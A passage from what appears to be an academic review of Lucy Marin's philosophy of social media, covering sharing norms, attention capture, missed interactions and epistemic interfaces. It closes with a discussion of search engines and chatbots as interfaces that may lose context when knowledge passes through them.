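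Heersmink can tell someone in a bad community what to do immediately and on her own, which Marin and Copeland mostly can't, since their remedy needs other people. The two views are compatible, because Marin and Copeland are asking which relationships help individual virtues to develop.

In *Who Should We Be Online?* (2023), Karen Frost-Arnold pays more attention to power. She asks what good conduct requires of people in different online roles and social positions. For example, someone from a dominant group who visits a marginalised group's forum may do best to read quietly and learn, although staying silent elsewhere might be cowardly.

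Critical engagement requires members of a community to treat each other as equally capable of reasoning. In practice, a woman who questions a popular claim may get abuse where a man would get an answer, so engaging is a greater burden for her. Marin and Copeland draw on a theory of oppression and mention that bubbles leave room for injustice, but they don't say how a community should share this burden.

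### Emotion and its scaffolds

Even without abuse, it takes some courage to admit that somebody else has the better argument. Many researchers blame bad thinking online on emotion, which they regard as fast and unreliable, whereas they see reason as slow and careful. Steinert, Marin and Roeser (2022), in *Feeling and thinking on social media*, reply that critical thinking is itself emotional, because it can threaten beliefs that a person has built her identity on. Being wrong about the weather in Amsterdam doesn't threaten her identity, but a pacifist who notices warlike thoughts in herself has to ask what kind of person she is, which is uncomfortable. A critical thinker examines this discomfort instead of pushing it away.

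Whether she manages this depends partly on the affective (emotional) scaffolds around her. In a friendly classroom where everyone makes mistakes, being wrong is bearable. On social media, users often treat opponents as enemies and win approval for being angry at them. Anger and fear fix users' attention on the threat and make them less open to other views, and their hostile replies put the next reader in the same mood. Steinert and colleagues call this kind of environment an "affective bubble". Their account also helps explain why students who do well in critical thinking courses often fail to use the skill elsewhere.

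Steinert and colleagues argue that emotions as such are not the problem, but they also say that platforms encourage the wrong kinds, such as unreflective gut reactions. This brings them closer to the view they reject than they suggest. Still, a designer who blames emotion will try to calm everyone down, while one who accepts their argument will try to make room for sympathy and curiosity.

Marin and Roeser had already taken this second approach in 2020. They argued that platforms have a rationalistic bias because they rely on text, which conveys information well but often loses the feeling behind it. In writing, it is hard to tell whether "Poor you!" is kind or cruel. People rarely type out mild feelings such as curiosity, but anger comes across easily in capital letters. So platforms designed as if only content mattered end up favouring outrage.

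They propose that when someone drafts a message with hostile words, the software should display the question "Are you sure you want to send this?" and possibly a suffering face. Instagram was already testing the question. They also suggest voice and video clips, so that people hear and see each other.

If text were the main cause, though, debate on video platforms should be much kinder. Marin and Roeser concede that YouTube has not always made users more emotionally aware, and that some people have radicalised themselves by watching its videos. The prompt is a safer proposal because it makes the writer think about the reader in any medium.

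### Attention as something to capture

Even a calm, open-minded person may not think for long if the platform keeps interrupting her. Voinea, Marin and Vică (2024) therefore extend the idea of scaffolds to attention. A scaffold can help a user with something she chose to do, as when an alarm reminds her of a colleague's birthday. A hostile scaffold works against the user's interests and for someone else's, usually its maker's. Their model of a hostile scaffold is the slot machine, which pays out often enough to keep people playing but not so often that the casino loses money.

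Platforms reward users with posts that stir strong feelings and with signs of approval such as likes. These rewards come unpredictably, which can make them more effective at building habits than regular ones. With pull-to-refresh, for example, a user drags the feed down and lets go. Sometimes something exciting appears and sometimes nothing does, so she tries again. Voinea and colleagues argue that this capture of attention weakens self-control, which leaves people less likely to reflect on how they came to believe something.

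As evidence, Voinea and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, which found that users behaved as if they were maximising social rewards. They also cite surveys in which 36% of American teenagers and 32% of adults thought they spent too much time on social media. Most people in both groups did not say this, and Voinea and colleagues accept that some users resist the temptations and get what they wanted. The comparison with gambling is also limited, because a casino sets a slot machine's payouts while likes come from other people. A like from a friend may be worth having, and a woman who checks her phone for one might be maintaining the friendship.

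Their remedies create a problem for Marin's wider position. They would prefer platforms to stop optimising for engagement, but they see little incentive for companies to do so without regulation. Until then, they conclude, users must be more mindful and schools must teach digital literacy. This is close to the advice that Marin and Copeland found inadequate, and it relies on users' self-control, which, on this account, the platform is weakening.

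### Attention as a relation to other people

Marin (2024), in *Attending to the Online Other*, asks how users attend to each other, whereas the slot machine comparison treats attention as something platforms take from users. She describes attention as a constantly changing ranking in which some things come to the front and others recede. Paying attention to a person differs from paying attention to a thing because the person can look back and ask something of us.

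Marin borrows an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. A mother-in-law dislikes her son's wife, then makes herself look again, and gradually comes to see her differently. Marin thinks platforms make it difficult to look again because they keep a few features of a person fixed in the foreground, a problem she calls "rigid saliences".

In 2015 an American dentist shot Cecil, a famous lion, on a hunting trip in Zimbabwe. People sent him death threats and left bad reviews of his practice, and his apology made no difference. A search for his name still brings up the lion. Marin objects that nothing the dentist does later can change what people notice about him, though she does not defend the hunt.

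Online, people also have to show their attention deliberately. If a man reads all his friend's updates and worries about her but never clicks or comments, she doesn't know he is there. Offline, she would have seen him look at her. This also gives Marin an answer to the problem of video. A YouTuber seems to look at her viewers, but she can't see them, so her face and voice don't create a relation with them.

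A user who resists the app's slot-machine pull, opening it for only ten minutes a day and concentrating perfectly, could still see everyone on it as a caricature. Marin probably makes offline life look too good compared with online life, since reputations get fixed in small towns too, and regulars on an old forum may know each other well. She grants that people who also know each other offline don't misread each other this way.

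Among strangers, however, it directly threatens critical engagement, which requires people to treat each other as thinkers who can change their minds. Suppose the mother leaves the anti-vaccine group and says so publicly. If strangers keep answering her old posts, she gets little of the recognition that Marin and Copeland say would help her trust her new judgement.

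## Sharing norms and the passage of knowledge between communities

Strangers keep finding the mother's old posts because other people share them. People can share someone else's post without comment, so it is unclear whether they vouch for what it says. In her 2021 paper on sharing, Marin argues that they usually don't. She also takes up the subject in *Functionaries of the Internet*. A woman who posts "The bridge is closed" asserts that the bridge is closed. If her neighbour shares the post, he only points at it, and strictly asserts only that she said so. Marin, following Emanuele Arielli, says he also presents it as worth his friends' attention.

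Many people who share a story take credit for it if it turns out to be true, but say they never endorsed it if it turns out to be false. The philosopher Regina Rini calls this "bent testimony". Marin thinks it arises because sharers leave the context unclear. If they say they believe the story, they are asserting it and have to answer for it.

This account works well for memes but less well for practical news. The neighbour's post about a bridge closure is worth his friends' attention only if the bridge really is closed, so by presenting the post as worth reading, he comes close to vouching for it, even if he adds no comment.

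### Which norms apply

On a site with a clear purpose, the norms for sharing and rating follow from that purpose. Someone who endorses a friend's skills on LinkedIn, for example, testifies that the friend has them. Facebook and Twitter serve no single purpose, and Marin finds three layers of norms there. The terms of service forbid hate speech and personal attacks. A "meta-norm of sociality" tacitly favours whatever expands people's networks and keeps them connecting. Within those limits, each group works out its own norms. If someone posts a painting without comment in a group for funny memes, members will assume it is a joke.

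Marin compares much of this sharing to gossip. People gossip partly to find out who shares their values, and they learn more about that from discussing an outrageous story than from discussing the weather. In a study she cites, many of the top reasons people gave for sharing misinformation had nothing to do with informing anyone. Platforms have a conflict of interest because they enforce the rules but benefit when a false story keeps people talking.

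Other researchers give truth a more central place. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *How do we stop people from sharing misinformation?*, Barnoy and colleagues want efforts against misinformation to focus on users' norms about truth, evidence and responsible sharing. Barnoy interviewed Facebook users who had shared misleading messages and found that they often gave the same excuses and justifications. People who make excuses usually accept that a norm applied to them, which counts against the comparison with gossip. But someone who says "I only meant it as a joke" is denying that the norm applied, so the strength of this evidence depends on which excuses people give.

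### A false story shared as a joke

Marin leaves users with one firm duty, to make clear why they are sharing something. A single word such as "funny" or "outrageous" can be enough. She even thinks that people who say they believe a conspiracy theory they share do less harm than people who share one silently and refuse to discuss it, because friends can argue with the believers. Believers must then give reasons when their friends ask.

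Marin holds that someone who shares misinformation because it is funny makes it quite clear that he doesn't think it is true. But true stories can be funny too. If a man shares a false story that the council plans to tax cats and writes "funny" above it, readers may think he believes it, since councils sometimes do odd things. To make his disbelief clear, he would need to write something like "funny, and obviously made up".

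Even that comment helps only the people who read it. His sister may share the original story without it, and a friend who scrolls past may remember the tax but forget that it was a joke. Marin partly blames readers who rely on a random friend for information, which she calls laziness. This seems harsh, since she also holds that people pick up beliefs on social media without looking for them. The duty she proposes makes it easier to decide what the man is responsible for, but it may do little to stop the story from spreading.

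### Misunderstandings that nobody intended

In January 2021 a Twitter user with about 200 followers wrote that Donald Trump would lose his benefits as a former president if he were impeached a second time. The claim was false, but the tweet drew roughly 175,000 shares and 750,000 likes. Marin (2022) discusses the case in *Enactive Principles for the Ethics of User Interactions on Social Media*. The user, whom she calls B. C., later explained that he had seen the claim on Facebook and it had made him feel good. Marin argues that the tweet stated a supposed fact, but the people who spread it were mostly expressing a wish that Trump would lose his privileges, so their wishful thinking looked like agreement about the facts.

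She explains such cases with an idea from enactive theories of cognition called participatory sense-making. For example, two people who meet on a narrow path adjust to each other's movements until they can pass, without having to work out what the other is thinking. Online, users mostly interpret words and images that others have posted. Someone who says something hurtful face to face can see its effect at once, but online he may never find out, or he may decide that the other person is too sensitive.

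Marin proposes three principles to make users more aware of how they affect each other:

- **Genuine encounter:** "Always look for the face of the other." Users should write as if the people they mention can read and answer, and so speak to them and never merely about them.
- **Handshake:** An interaction is finished only when someone has responded and the person who started it has acknowledged the response.
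- **Shared symbolic space:** Users rely on one another and can be harmed by what others do, because "the online environment is the sum of all our actions". They should enrich their own community without destroying others.

The handshake principle takes its name from a procedure that computers use to confirm that each is receiving the other's messages. Marin proposes building it into Twitter. After a small number of retweets, such as ten, the platform would tell the author that people are engaging with the tweet, ask him to read their responses and let him change the tweet. B. C. would have had this chance long before his tweet reached hundreds of thousands of people. But if authors can change a tweet after others have shared it, those people may end up sharing something they never chose to share, so the platform would have to notify them too.

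The genuine encounter principle is too strict as it stands. Marin's example of a violation is an angry tweet about Trump that treats him as if he couldn't answer, but citizens need to discuss a president among themselves. Employees may also need to warn each other about an abusive manager without including him. Marin cites research showing that gossip can give a voice to oppressed people who have no official channel. The principle is more convincing as advice about how to treat ordinary strangers.

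### When users play different language games

Marin and Vică (2024), in *Hic sunt leones*, extend the problem from single posts to whole communities. They use Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a way of using words that makes sense within a group's shared practices. On r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum for amateur investors, "diamond hands" meant holding on to a stock despite a rise in its price. In January 2021, Elon Musk tweeted "Gamestonk!" with a link to the forum. Outsiders then began using its slang in conversations unrelated to stocks, confusing people who had never seen it.

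Marin and Vică use the term "missed interactions" for online exchanges that nobody completes. If a stranger tries to hug you in the street and you step away, he learns that the hug was unwelcome. When the singer Adele posted a picture that showed her weight loss, she got both praise and angry comments and could choose which to believe, and the angry commenters didn't find out whether they had gone too far. Marin and Vică conclude that online rudeness is often a result of missed interactions rather than their cause.

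Offline, institutions such as schools, rituals and families help people to know which norms apply. A Reddit forum has something similar in its posted rules and its moderators. The larger platforms mix many communities in one feed, and their terms of service mainly tell users what they must not do. Marin and Vică want platforms to redesign their algorithms and interfaces so that these do the work of institutions. Their guiding principle is "user orientation", which has three levels:

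- **Informational:** Users can find their way through what is on the screen, which endless scrolling makes difficult.
- **Normative:** Users can judge whom to trust. They now tend to go by likes and follower counts, which measure popularity.
- **Semantic-pragmatic:** Users can tell which language game they have entered and when it changes.

Marin and Vică admit that they don't yet know how to design for the semantic-pragmatic level, and suggest that platforms might begin by opening design decisions to wider communities. A partial answer, drawing on their example of "diamond hands", might be for each post to carry a link to its home forum's rules wherever it went, so that a newcomer could look up the phrase. This wouldn't work for coded phrases that a group uses to avoid outsiders' notice, because the group doesn't want to explain them. An outsider would have to decode them, but Marin and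 Vică don't want designers to favour one community's way of life over another's.

They also hold designers more responsible than users for what happens on a platform, since users can act only within the design. They accept that managers often make the decisions, and say that responsibility then extends to the managers and the company.

### Epistemic interfaces

TU Delft's *Interface ethics/ epistemology* (2023) announces a talk in which Marin would present a broader approach as a new research direction, with the sharing of misinformation as her case study. Her 2024 paper defines an epistemic interface as any technical system, person or institution that helps knowledge and other "epistemic goods" pass from one epistemic environment to another, or to an outsider. An interface counts as epistemic only if it also affects someone's epistemic agency, and this depends on how people use it, whatever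 its makers intended.

A search engine is an epistemic interface for someone who builds knowledge from its results. A library is an institutional example, especially if its staff teach visitors to recognise predatory journals. A teacher becomes a human interface when she meets with parents. Her pupils take evolution for granted during lessons, but when a parent objects to it, she has to defend it to someone who doesn't accept the school's standards. Marin points out that people often notice the border between two environments only when someone has to act as an interface.

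She offers two criteria for a healthy interface and illustrates both with a caregiver who reports a symptom to medical staff. Suppose a woman who looks after her father at home tells a nurse that he hasn't been himself since Tuesday. If the staff ignore her because this sounds vague, her observation is lost. If a doctor recognises it as a possible sign of infection and orders a test, her observation has reached the hospital in a form the staff can use.

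Marin's criterion for two environments is that one picks up something valuable from the other, even if its form changes. For an individual dealing with an environment, the criterion is that the person's "epistemic flourishing" survives to some extent. At the hospital, staff must at least take reports like the daughter's seriously as a matter of routine, and ideally also explain to her why what she noticed matters. One attentive doctor isn't enough, because the hospital needs rules that work whoever is on duty.

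Both criteria are useful because an interface can meet one and fail the other. The doctor might order the right test and tell the daughter nothing. Her father would get treatment, but she would be no better at recognising the next infection.

### Too little exchange and too much

Marin uses the concept to redescribe familiar problems such as epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. Both have too little exchange with the outside, by accident in the case of bubbles but deliberately in echo chambers.

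The opposite problem is epistemic flooding, the philosopher Glenn Anderau's term for situations in which people routinely meet more information than they can carefully process. Much of it may be repetition, as when many YouTubers take up the same theme, and this can create a false impression of consensus. Marin counts flooding as an interface problem only when the information comes from another environment. For example, a birdwatching forum might accept a sighting only with a clear photograph. If a rumour about a rare eagle goes viral and thousands of newcomers post blurry pictures and guesses, members can no longer apply that standard, and some may start to wonder why they had it, even though nobody has argued against it.

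Social epistemologists already had two similar concepts. One is Mark Alfano and Emily Sullivan's "epistemic conduit", which is any person or thing that passes on information in a network. A conduit may operate within a single community, while an interface translates between two. A nurse who copies the daughter's words into a file is a conduit, and the doctor who works out what they might mean medically is an interface.

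Context collapse happens when separate audiences merge, so people misread a remark meant for someone else. It affects individual remarks and can happen within one community. A faulty interface is a lasting problem between two communities that can't use each other's results because their norms differ.

Marin also writes that interfaces aim to support people's pursuit of knowledge, or at least not to interfere with it, whereas conduits simply transmit. This contrast is less convincing because it is hard to reconcile with her view that the makers' intentions don't matter, and with her many examples of interfaces that do interfere. It is also unnecessary, since translation is enough to distinguish interfaces from conduits.

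### Are platforms hostile to someone who only wants fun?

In his later work on "hostile epistemology", Nguyen describes environments whose features exploit people's cognitive vulnerabilities. Marin agrees that platforms do this, but she denies that it makes them hostile to knowledge for everyone. A platform is epistemically hostile for a man who needs information about a medicine and keeps getting distracted by funny clips, but not for his sister, who opened the app to watch them. Marin adds that platforms carry true information as well as false, and that people have other sources, most of them better.

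But the sister may absorb a false claim about the medicine between two clips. Marin raises this objection in a footnote, citing Boaz Miller and Isaac Record's view that users are responsible for mistaken beliefs they gather passively. She calls the objection relevant but says she has no space to address it. It is hard to set aside because, in her earlier work, the woman who repeated a half-remembered Facebook link at dinner had also gone online to unwind.

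One solution is to judge platforms by the aims a person has when she later uses what she absorbed, as well as the aims she had when she opened the app. The sister wants to laugh on Sunday, but when her child has a fever on Wednesday, she wants the truth about the medicine. By this standard, platforms are hostile to many more people than Marin allows.

### Can the norms be neutral?

Marin wants the norms for interfaces to be neutral between communities. She suggests that a theology seminar may value skilful interpretation of doctrine above critical thinking, and that outsiders shouldn't judge it by a laboratory's standards. Yet she also writes that the ideas people bring out of an echo chamber, such as its "insights" about vaccines, have no value to the outside world, because members produced them for a closed community and never meant them for dialogue.

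This means judging a claim by its source. Suppose several parents in the anti-vaccine group notice the same rash in their children after injections from one batch. The group may be wrong about almost everything else, but a drug regulator should want to hear about the rash, just as the hospital should want to hear from the daughter. A better test is whether someone outside the group can check the claim. The report of the rash might pass that test, though most of the group's theories would not.

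Such a test isn't neutral, because it favours communities that care about evidence. But Marin's tentative norms aren't entirely neutral either, since they require every epistemic environment to have some exchange with others, which a secluded religious order might reject. She could give up strict neutrality and still let the theologians run their seminar as they like, because outsiders need to check only the claims they are asked to rely on.

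### Search engines and chatbots as interfaces

In Marin's account, a search engine has a layer of stored data, a layer of algorithms that select and rank it, and the page of results. The user sees only the results, so she can't tell what the algorithms left out. ChatGPT is also an epistemic interface for people who consult it as if it were an expert.

Marin explains why she doesn't simply call ChatGPT an unreliable source of testimony. A student who relies on a lecturer is supposed to know how people at a university justify what they say, but someone who relies on ChatGPT is an outsider who knows neither where its information comes from nor which standards that information has met. Marin complained in 2024 that ChatGPT didn't reveal its sources, how it combined them or when it was making things up.

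The complaint about sources is partly out of date, because ChatGPT and other chatbots can now search the web and link to the pages they use. A user who follows the links can check an answer and so regain some control. But a link doesn't show how the system weighed that page against others, and answers produced without a search may have no links at all. Marin's complaint about how chatbots combine their sources has held up better.

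Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models increasingly act as epistemic agents, which can pursue epistemic goals autonomously and shape the knowledge that people share. This description fits a system that decides for itself what to look up and which sources to discard. Marin's 2024 definition reserves epistemic agency for humans, but she allows that any device or agent, human or not, can be an interface. A system that reports to a user is therefore still an interface, and one can still ask what was lost when knowledge passed through it.

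Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, asks how AI affects someone who is trying to revise a belief. His example, adapted from another philosopher, is Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that this has no scientific basis. AI can make the belief harder for her to give up. Propagandists can use AI to target her, and algorithms can help keep her in a bubble. AI can also make statistics the default kind of knowledge, so that she sees a correlation between skin colour and success without learning what causes it. She is still free to change her mind, but keeping the old belief takes less effort.

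Coeckelbergh's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often this happens. A chatbot might well explain the causes to Claire if she asked. Marin's concept adds an explanation of what goes wrong with the statistic. The researchers who calculated it may know that discrimination could explain the correlation, but that knowledge, which would have helped Claire most, is lost when the number passes to her. Coeckelbergh recommends educating the public to use different kinds of knowledge, including science. Marin's criteria would also require the system to give Claire the explanation along with the number, whether or not she asks.
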